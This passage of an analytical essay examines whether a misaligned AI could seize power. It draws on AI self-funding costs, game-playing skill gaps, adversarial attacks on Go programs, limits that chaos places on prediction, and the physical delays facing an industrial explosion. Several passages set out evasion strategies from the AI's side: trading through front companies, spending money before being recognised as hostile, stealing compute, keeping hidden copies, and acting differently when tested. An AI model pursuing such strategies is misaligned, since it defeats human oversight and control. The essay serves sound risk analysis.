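An AI working for itself would also have to pay for its own computing. On AISI's hardest range, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour, or about $96,000 for a year of continuous work. A good software engineer earns more than that, so a copy with similar skills could support itself if it found customers. But at the same price, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would cost about $29 trillion a year, roughly the annual output of the United States. They could not all cover their costs by doing today's jobs, because so many new workers would drive down wages. Cheaper computing would ease this problem. A task that typically cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra cost $168 with its successor.

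Financial markets might offer a faster route, but other traders and governments could limit how much an AI gained from them. One reader of *Superintelligence 8* worried that an AI could trade well enough to own a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets before letting one trader become so dominant. A large trader also moves prices against itself, and other traders will stop doing business with someone who always wins. An AI might avoid attention by trading through many human-owned companies, but then it would depend on the owners to hand over the profits.

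Money is also useful only while other people honour it. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves within days of the invasion of Ukraine. They could also freeze accounts they had linked to a hostile AI. An AI would therefore get the most from its money by spending it before anyone recognised the AI as an enemy, on computers, factories and allies that a bank can't freeze.

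## What games show about gaps in skill

Games give the best measurements of how far a gap in skill decides a contest, and how much extra material or luck can make up for it. People can replay a game as many times as they like to see how often the better player wins, which they can't do with a war or an election.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

A beginner watching Garry Kasparov play chess against a weak opponent can't predict his next move but can be almost sure he will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what this beginner means by calling Kasparov a highly intelligent player, and compares him with "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. In any position, the beginner would predict the same move for both men, the one that looks best to the beginner. Believing that Kasparov is stronger changes only the beginner's prediction about who would win if the two played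 each other.

*Vingean uncertainty* describes an observer who is less confident about an intelligent program's exact actions but more confident about their final outcome, and names this state after Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, to explain why the actions are hard to predict. Anyone who could predict its every move could play at least as well by making those moves.

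Suppose an observer thinks that ten moves are equally likely each time the stronger player moves. Over 40 moves there are 10^40 possible sequences, each with a negligible probability, so the forecast over moves is very spread out. The chance of a win is

P(win) = Σ P(sequence) × P(win | sequence)

where the sum covers every sequence. If nearly all the sequences a strong player might choose lead to a win, P(win) could still be 0.99, and the forecast over results is concentrated.

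A reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* compares this with a pinball machine, where nobody can predict the bounces but the ball always ends up at the bottom. The reader adds that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will end up, whereas predicting Kasparov's result also requires knowing that he is trying to win. Likewise, a forecast that an AI would take over the world needs a premise about its aims as well as its abilities. Unpredictability is not enough to support such a forecast, because an incompetent player or a chaotic system with no intelligence can be unpredictable too.

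*The Futility of Intelligence* objects that "intelligence" can become an empty explanation for anything, unlike speed as an explanation for why a cheetah will win a race. A stopwatch can measure the cheetah's speed before the race. Kasparov's earlier results are similar evidence of his skill before a chess game, but an AI that has never tried to seize power has no such record of its ability to do so.

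Confidence then has to come from other evidence, such as success at similar tasks. *GENSTRAT* (2026) ranked language models by their play in computer-generated betting games and found that the ranking carried over to six other two-player games. It did not test games with more than two players or games that require cooperation. But success at some games may not carry over to one that looks easier. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes a study in which learning patterns was not enough to master Nim, a children's matchstick game with a known perfect strategy.

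The game must also leave room for a better player to do better. No superintelligence could reliably beat a careful person at tic-tac-toe. *What is Vinge's principle?* calls a domain "rich" if people can't find the best strategies in it, as in chess, or can't put firm limits on what is achievable, as in geopolitics. World politics is clearly rich, but this shows only that surprising victories are possible. We have no track record of contests between AI and humanity, so I think it would be a mistake to be as confident that an AI would win one as that Kasparov would beat a beginner.

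### What a rating gap means

Elo ratings turn a gap in skill into a forecast. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Each 400-point increase in the rating gap between two players multiplies the ratio of their expected scores by ten. The ratio is 10 to 1 at a gap of 400 points and 100 to 1 at 800, roughly the gap between a grandmaster and an ordinary club player.

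The formula assumes that a single number captures each player's strength. It also sets no limit on how strong a player can be, but some games do. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the checkers champion Marion Tinsley lost only seven games in a 45-year career, two of them to the program Chinook. Chinook's creators proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Even a perfect player would therefore have drawn most of its games against Tinsley, winning only when he made a mistake.

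### Handicaps as a rate of exchange

Handicap games show how much material a more skilful player can do without. Supporters of the chess program Leela Chess Zero run versions that start without a knight, a rook or a queen, and these have played over a million games online.

The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the project, has published many of the results. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) describes a match against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024) gives the practice results of Benjamin, a three-time American champion. The table also includes a match from *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) and two sets of results from *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025). Times in the table are for the human player, with the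 extra seconds added at each move.

| Leela's missing piece | Opponent | Time | Leela's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 13, 2, 1 |
| Knight | Benjamin | 10 min + 3 s | 62, 14, 1 |
| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 14, 2, 2 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 39, 11, 9 |
| Rook | Club players and masters, average rating 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 18, 8, 5 |

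A queen is a much larger handicap. In ten-minute games, Benjamin scored 94 per cent against the version without a queen. Nakamura only drew a match against it, but at bullet speed, with about a minute per player, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. In 2026 the project offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won by 20 points to 14.

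How large a handicap superhuman skill can overcome depends heavily on how long the opponent has to think. Leela Chess Zero's report estimates from the Jerusalem games that in slow chess, Leela without a rook is an even match for a player rated about 2400, and without a knight for one rated about 2600. In blitz, Leela without a rook performed at about 2900. The report puts the difference between slow and fast play at about 600 points. Under the Elo formula, a player with a 600-point advantage is expected to score 97 per cent.

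Extra time helps because the person starts with a winning position and only has to avoid spoiling it, but that is still hard. In Jerusalem, where Leela played without a rook, everyone who beat it had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent, as rated by a standard program, and some people lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Leela won by keeping the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something. The people who beat it did so by simplifying the game.

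How large a handicap a program can overcome also depends on what it has learned about its opponent. A standard chess program looks for the best move against the best reply, which helps little when every move loses to perfect play. Marcogio9 explains that the team trained Leela on handicap games against a program that imitated strong human players. The best previous result at similar speeds was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses against grandmasters with an extra knight, far worse than Leela's result against Lenderman. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler notes that in these games playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means giving away more pawns.

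In Go, the weaker player gets a head start by placing extra stones on the board. In 2018 the program Fine Art beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie after giving him two stones. This is weak evidence because it was only one game. The handicap was modest, since strong amateurs may give beginners nine stones.

Skill can't make up for every shortage. A chess player with only a king can't checkmate anyone, however well they play.

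### Luck and hidden information

The more luck affects a game, the more rounds a better player needs to show their superiority. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, winning an average of about 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). If the result of a single hand typically varies by about 15 big blinds, a figure chosen for illustration, a player with that advantage would be ahead after 100 hands only about 54 per cent of the time. The chance rises to about 84 per cent after 10,000 hands and 97.5 per cent after 40,000.

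Hidden information has a similar effect. In Stratego, a war board game, each player arranges 40 pieces whose identities the other can't see. A player who always did the same thing would give away what they were hiding. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that strong players have to randomise a good deal, so competent players beat top players more often than in chess.

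Their program, Ataraxos, still beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The games took place over three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he had a chance to find and exploit a weakness. An 85 per cent score corresponds to an Elo lead of about 300 points, though Sokota and colleagues warn that randomisation makes gaps in skill look smaller in Stratego. Training the program cost only a few thousand dollars.

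A superhuman player can still lose often. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players can't see everything their opponents are doing. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first player still won about a quarter of their games. If each game were independent, the agent would win a best-of-seven match against that player about 92 per cent of the time.

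An attempt to take over the world might be more like one game than a long match. A cautious AI could try to turn it into a match by taking many small risks that it could survive, such as thefts or secret deals, though it would then need to stay hidden for longer.

### How a weak program beat KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that even top professionals normally can't beat. Tony Wang and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that a much weaker program could beat it. They trained this adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, so it learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

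The adversary won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that examined thousands of positions before each move. Human amateurs can beat the adversary, and KataGo can beat the amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe three players who beat one another in a circle. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. He also won 14 of 15 games against another strong program, and once beat that program after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

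KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The new versions resisted the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries, one of which beat a December 2023 version in 65 per cent of games. The developer added the new attacks to KataGo's training, but another adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

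Tseng and colleagues also tried two repairs of their own. They first trained a version of KataGo for nine rounds, with attacker and defender taking turns to improve. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, then won 81 per cent of games against it at a moderate search setting. They also built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, and ring attacks beat that too. They suspect that the weakness comes from learning by self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn to handle such positions.

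The repairs made attacks less successful and require more resources. The newest version tested dates from May 2024, so the tests don't establish whether the latest KataGo is still vulnerable. But they show that a system can be superhuman on average and still make a mistake that an amateur wouldn't, and that fixing known examples may not remove the underlying problem.

This is encouraging for people who might have to resist a superhuman AI, but the attackers had the unusual advantage of playing as many games as they liked against an opponent that didn't learn from its defeats. An AI's developers might be able to do the same with a copy of their own system, though the copy might behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested. The AI could also use the method against people. It couldn't practise on unchanging copies of them, but Leela's training shows that an imitation of human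 play can be enough to learn what mistakes people make.

### From games to the world

Game programs learn from far more practice than an AI could get in the real world. Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself before it faced Niemeijer. Sokota and colleagues limit their optimism to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Developers can build such simulators for computer networks but not for politics, where an AI would have to rely much more on general knowledge and on experience gained slowly in the world. People have no practice at fighting a superintelligence either, but they have long experience of wars, frauds and coups, most of which an AI could read about.

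Outside a game, the rules can also change. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't foresee a chess program's moves but knows that it won't knock over the board. People have no such guarantee about an AI that can act outside a game. It might use a security flaw or a technology that its opponents don't know exists. But people can also do things that no chess player can, such as cutting off the power or banning a system. This freedom probably favours people at first, because they own the machines and make the laws, but it favours the AI if they don't realise that a contest has begun.

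Most of the games in this section have two players, so nobody can join the weaker side. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances and can combine against whoever gets too strong. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against people and finished in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than once. It was much less dominant than the best chess programs, though newer systems may do better. An AI with a clear lead in the real world might also face an alliance against it, unless it won over some of the members first.

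Players also usually begin a game with equal forces or an agreed handicap. Leela without a rook still has 15 of its 16 pieces and pawns, while an AI trying to take over might start with far fewer resources than its opponents, as some human conquerors did. Unlike a chess player, though, the AI could add to its resources by earning money or stealing computing power before it did anything openly hostile.

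If people only need to keep the control they already have, a draw against an AI is a success. In Jerusalem, people playing against Leela, which started without a rook, scored only 29 per cent but avoided defeat in 13 of 31 games, or 42 per cent. In a struggle for control, though, people would have to keep succeeding, and a 42 per cent chance of avoiding defeat each time gives only about a 7 per cent chance of doing so three times in a row. How many attempts an AI would get depends on whether people noticed the first one and could shut down every copy involved.

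## Limits on predicting and planning

A chess program can plan many moves ahead because the rules determine exactly what each move does. Outside games, something too small for the planner to measure can decide whether a plan works. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future from the present state of everything in nature. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no intellect could get precise enough measurements to do this, so extra intelligence can't improve some abilities beyond a certain point.

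### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, small errors in the known starting state grow exponentially, so prediction fails after a finite time. That time is roughly

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here δ is the error in measuring the starting state, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and λ (the Lyapunov exponent) is the rate at which errors grow. Because the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm (ln) of measurement precision, each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same amount of time, about 2.3/λ, however hard it was to achieve.

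The research group AI Impacts works through the example of a pinball bouncing between three round bumpers, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the others. If two balls hit a bumper at slightly different points, its curved surface sends them off at different angles. By the next bumper, the gap between them is at least five times as wide. An initial error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, therefore grows after 12 bounces to

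10^−10 × 5^12 ≈ 0.024 metres

or 2.4 cm. That is more than a bumper's radius, so nobody could say whether the ball would hit the next bumper or miss it.

A camera that located the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would allow a forecast of about three bounces. Atomic precision, which is a million times finer, would extend that to only about 12. A further thousandfold improvement would add about four more bounces, but quantum mechanics rules it out, because measuring the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

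### Computational irreducibility

Another obstacle to prediction is what the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to work through about a million steps. Astronomers, by contrast, can predict an eclipse in 2100 without working out the Moon's position on every day before it. Wolfram's best-known example of irreducibility is Rule 30, in which each cell in a row turns black or white at each step depending on its own colour and its two neighbours'. Starting from a single black cell, the pattern soon looks random. Nobody has found a shortcut to the central cell's colour at a given step, or proved that none exists.

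The starting row of Rule 30 is known exactly, so the only difficulty in predicting later rows is computing them. A forecaster whose computer runs faster than the process can still predict it. In a chaotic system, more computing doesn't help once measurement error is the main problem. A chaotic process can also have a shortcut that skips the intermediate steps. One example starts with a number x between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubles it and drops any whole-number part. Errors double at every step, but the result after n steps is just the fractional part of 2^n × x.

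An AI with far more compute than its opponents would therefore gain a larger advantage in predicting irreducible systems than in predicting chaotic ones. It may not always need the extra compute. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that the large-scale behaviour of some apparently irreducible systems is easy to predict. Planners often need to know only that large-scale behaviour.

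### Weather as a test case

The traditional limit of about two weeks for weather forecasts goes back to a 1966 estimate that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) describes a stricter limit than the formula implies, a fixed horizon that no reduction in the initial error can extend. Errors grow faster at smaller scales, so the growth rate λ rises as the initial error δ shrinks. If each tenfold improvement in measurement extended the forecast by half as much as the one before, all the improvements together could extend it by no more than twice as much as the first. The meteorologists Craig and Selz estimate that forecasts for the middle latitudes could still be extended by about a week.

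Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a Google AI weather model, to re-forecast the weather of 2020 from 732 starting times. They repeatedly adjusted each forecast's starting conditions to bring it closer to the weather that actually followed. This cut errors at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In 61 of the forecasts, which they tuned over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days, and some skill remained at 33 days.

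Some of the adjustments may compensate for GraphCast's own faults rather than correct errors in the measured atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim put the same adjusted starting conditions into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. They accept that the adjustments do both. But the starting conditions contain only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the month of weather they reproduce, so the tuning can't simply have stored that weather.

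GraphCast may also be a poor guide to how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI weather models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors because their training data leave out small, fast processes. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances an hour at a time came closer to showing this growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days, compared with 9.3 days for the version that advances a day at a time. A model can thus forecast well partly because it simulates a smoother atmosphere than the real one.

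Vonich and Hakim cannot find their adjustments without already knowing the outcome. Even if someone found a way to do so, predictions would reach about a month ahead, which is of little use for a plan that takes years.

*Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether simulated weather stays realistic. A realistic forecast can still be wrong, so despite its title, the study does not test the same claim. The team ran nine AI models for up to two simulated years. FourCastNet produced impossible values after little more than a week, while Aurora stayed stable throughout and kept the seasons in order. Aurora even recovered realistic weather after the team started it from a picture of a cat. It had learned what weather is like at a given time of year, which is different from predicting the weather on a given day.

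Knowing what is typical is still useful. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not, although in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably. A farmer can use July's average rainfall to choose crops without knowing whether it will rain on July 14th.

### Forecasting human affairs

People may be harder to predict than the weather, because no agreed equations describe their behaviour and they react to forecasts. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported on a contest based on the Fragile Families study, which had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth. The 160 teams received thousands of facts about each family up to the child's ninth year and predicted six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

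The best entries explained about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, which reduces the typical error by only about 11 per cent. They explained only about 5 per cent in the other four outcomes. The best machine-learning models were barely better than a simple model with four variables. These results suggest that a large file on someone may be little help in predicting what will happen to them six years later. They don't establish a ceiling on prediction, because a few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning and the data lacked many details of the families' lives.

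The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the average political expert was hardly more accurate than simple rules of thumb, and that accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. His later tournaments identified a small group of much better forecasters, called "superforecasters". A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Skilled forecasters can therefore predict considerably further ahead than ordinary ones, at least within the first year.

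AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish the accuracy of the best AI systems from that of superforecasters on its benchmark. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants.

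*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. It attributes the gains mostly to speed, since research that would take the author a week takes an AI half an hour. The results don't yet refute Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Matching the best people is a lower standard than outperforming them, and the Cup's questions covered only a few months.

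A planner also has to forecast what would happen if it took one action instead of another, and these contests mostly leave out such questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on "if X, then Y" questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these conditional questions.

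### Whether long plans favour AI

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that AI's advantage would be smallest in long-term strategy. Beyond some horizon, they said, a sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb, so extra intelligence stops helping. They compared a company run by an AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers. Both companies benefit from AI in work they can test as soon as it is finished, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, but neither can test a ten-year strategy in advance. If they are right, an AI trying to take over would face people with access to most of its useful abilities.

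Long plans are also hard to learn by reward, because an AI gets little guidance if most of its attempts fail before the reward arrives. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, about 37 per cent of 100-step attempts reach the reward, but only about 0.004 per cent of 1,000-step attempts do.

Barak and Edelman also cite the Swedish military's intelligence tests, on which future doctors scored higher on average than future heads of large companies or members of parliament. This is weak evidence, because medical schools select for academic ability and voters mostly don't. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that the pattern could also arise if leaders need charisma and charisma trades off somewhat against intelligence. It accepts that extra intelligence brings smaller gains in chaotic settings but doubts that people with narrow AI tools could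 match a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that are predictable in principle.

Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest for plans whose results appear only at the end, but many long plans can be checked along the way. An AI that wanted more computers could earn some money, check that it had arrived, rent a server and check that it worked. Each step would be the kind of short task that Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at.

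### Steering instead of predicting

Expert pinball players show that control doesn't require long-range prediction. They catch the ball on the flippers, then aim it at ramps that score points and return it to the flippers, so it spends little time among the bumpers. AI Impacts gives this example but still concludes that chaos limits a player's skill. That conclusion is too strong, because a player who avoids the bumpers can keep scoring long after any forecast of the ball's path would have failed.

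A player who could also nudge the ball between bumpers would need to predict only as far as the next nudge. The prediction-horizon formula then gives the longest safe gap between nudges instead of the longest possible plan. With a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, a precise nudge every three bounces could keep the ball on course indefinitely. The nudges could be tiny because the bounces magnify small corrections just as they magnify small errors. Fusion researchers similarly use fast magnetic controls to hold an unstable plasma in place.

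Steering a system requires frequent measurements and a way to act on them. John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, hoped that people would learn to control the weather, but so far they have managed only local effects, through methods such as cloud seeding. An AI trying to steer a government would have to keep watching and influencing officials, and each contact would give someone a chance to notice. Limiting contact to avoid detection would make it harder for the AI to correct course.

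An AI could also choose plans that work in many possible futures. Money, spare computers and hidden copies of itself would be useful whoever won the next election, and could help in an emergency the AI had not foreseen.

An AI could also make the world more regular, as engineers do when they run trains on tracks. For example, it could use automated factories in place of suppliers who might change their minds. It would already need considerable power to do much of this, and imposed order can fail. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with neat rows of spruce, which were easy to count and harvest, but the second generation of trees grew poorly.

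Finally, an AI needs only to plan better than its opponents, who face the same chaos. In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a brief improvement in the weather over the English Channel. German forecasters, who had far fewer observations from the Atlantic, expected storms to make a landing unlikely, and Field Marshal Rommel was at home in Germany when the invasion began. The slightly better forecast helped the Allies surprise the Germans, although it was better mainly because the Allies had better data. Opponents can also make themselves harder to predict by acting at random.

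### Which plans remain possible

Chaos rules out plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions with no chance to correct them. AI Impacts describes stories in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes its guard's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a series of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could foresee such a chain, because it depends on details that nobody can measure. Chaos probably also rules out manipulating someone by simulating their brain exactly, since AI Impacts estimates that chaotic activity in neurons would typically make such a simulation diverge from the real brain in less than a second.

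Chaos is much less of a problem for a plan that needs only averages. An AI looking for a few helpers among thousands of people would need to know roughly how many would agree, not which ones. Chaos also offers little protection against short attacks that give the attacker constant feedback. For example, when GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network, it could test each idea before relying on it.

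A plan is harder to carry out when it is secret, takes years, depends on how particular people react, and has to work the first time. Such a plan could still succeed despite chaos, but the planner would need forecasts that reach further ahead than any person or AI has yet predicted reliably.

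## Physical delays between designing and building

A plan that needs no long-range forecasts can still take years, because someone has to build and test what the planner designs. Moderna settled on the design of its covid vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Manufacturing, trials and approval took nearly all of the 11 months in between, so designing the vaccine instantly would have saved about two days.

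### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about computers that split a job between many processors. The formula named after him gives the overall speed-up, S, when one part of a job gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that this part took, and s is how many times faster it becomes. If thinking takes 80 per cent of a project and becomes 1,000 times faster, then

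S = 1 / (0.2 + 0.0008) ≈ 4.98

A five-year project would still take about a year. Making the thinking another 1,000 times faster would raise S only to 5.00, but halving the time everything else takes would raise it to 9.9.

The formula assumes that the work other than thinking stays the same. A clever planner might redesign the project to need fewer experiments or less construction, and most of the disagreement about AI is about how much of this work can be avoided.

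### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists use "marginal return" for the extra output that one more unit of an input brings. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay, proposed treating intelligence in the same way and asking what runs short when there is plenty of it. He listed five limiting factors:

- The speed of the outside world: cells, animals, machines and people all take time to respond.
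- The need for data: particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity, including the chaos that limits forecasts.
- Constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light.

The constraints from humans depend on what the AI is willing to do. Amodei notes that a well-behaved AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people. An AI trying to seize power might, so it could skip clinical trials. It would still have to find out whether its designs worked, and people might notice it breaking the rules.

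Amodei expects these factors to limit intelligence at first, then matter less as AI finds ways around them, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces a slow experiment on animals. He guesses that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. His main reason is that much of the progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, mostly new tools, and the same people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Scientists had known about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes.

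He is also open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. The two rates are similar, but some experiments take a fixed time and must be done in sequence, which could use up most of a single year. Over a decade, AI could run many such sequences in parallel. If he is right, physical delays would postpone an AI's first new technology more than they would limit the number that followed.

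### Weak links

Economists have put numbers on this idea with "weak link" models, in which every task is necessary and the least productive ones hold back the total. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research team that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. In his main example, if AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that account for a share x of the budget, research speeds up by a factor of

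1 / (1 − x)²

One factor of 1/(1 − x) comes from Amdahl's law, applied to spending instead of time. The other comes from moving the money saved to the remaining tasks. The table assumes that machines of all kinds initially account for a third of the budget.

| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the work machines do now | 1.44 times |
| All the work machines do now | 2.25 times |
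| All of that, plus 25% of human researchers' tasks | 4 times |
| All of that, plus 90% of human researchers' tasks | 225 times |

In this example, AI can't make research ten times faster, however intelligent it is, until it can do about half of what human researchers do. Benjamin Jones notes that a computer can invert a matrix in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. But in his formula, money can relieve every bottleneck. A team can hire more technicians, but spending more won't make cells divide faster, so Amdahl's original formula is a better guide when the delay comes from waiting for a physical process.

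Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the weak-links idea to the whole American economy. They calculate that GDP would rise by about 2 per cent if everything software now does were automated with infinite productivity, and by 18 per cent if all cognitive work were. The second figure depends heavily on how easily tasks can substitute for one another. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.75 instead of their preferred 0.3, GDP would more than triple. The calculation also holds the output of every other task fixed, so it leaves out anything the former office workers might produce in other jobs.

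In Jones and Tonetti's fuller model, automation spreads to more tasks and also speeds up research. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent above its earlier trend. If the whole economy instead improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines can do the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti call these results preliminary, and they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over.

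GDP is a poor measure of danger. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring the risks forward, because damage to one link can do great harm. A hacker with no skill in farming or construction could still do enormous harm by bringing down a country's payment system.

### The case for an industrial explosion

In weak-link models, growth can become explosive if machines do everything, including physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, think machines eventually would (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). Factories now need people, so a country that keeps adding machines runs short of workers. Robots that could build more robots would remove that limit, and industry could then grow by copying itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion.

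MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the automation of industry to begin gradually, with AI systems designing robots and managing the people who build them. As the robots improved, they would take over mining, assembly, construction and chip-making. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that output could then double every few years, or even every few months, at current construction speeds. In one of their examples, automated factories take two years to copy themselves and devote three-quarters of their capacity to doing so, so their number doubles about every two and a half years. Later technology might be much faster. Fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, so physics allows complex machinery to copy itself quickly, but engineers may not be able to build machines that do the same.

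*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates growth from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. It calculates that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its physical output about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Growth would be this fast mainly because an automated economy could reinvest most of its output. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, because extra factories would have nobody to work in them.

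These are maximum rates for an economy that is already automated. Binder estimates that, starting from today's economy, total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. He also assumes an AI that can do all human cognitive work, which he says current systems can't. He argues that such an AI could operate robots too, because some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. I think this is the weakest step in his argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, and a robot can't undo a mistake with a welding torch the way an office worker can undo one on a screen.

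Binder has a better answer to the weak-link objection. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do the one that remained. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives less than a fourfold gain from perfectly automating 95 per cent of tasks, because it doesn't include workers moving to the other 5 per cent. Binder's assumption that workers can switch tasks is more realistic over a decade than over a year, since an accountant would need training before she could wire a factory.

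Regulation could also slow the process. According to Forethought, Binder's estimate of roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation, presumably because the tables describe an economy that already has many regulations. A ban would be a bigger obstacle, though Binder doubts that every country would comply with one.

Even on these estimates, an industrial explosion takes years and fills the landscape with mines, factories and power stations. An AI could hardly carry one out in secret, so it would need people's consent or enough power to ignore them.

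### How long construction takes

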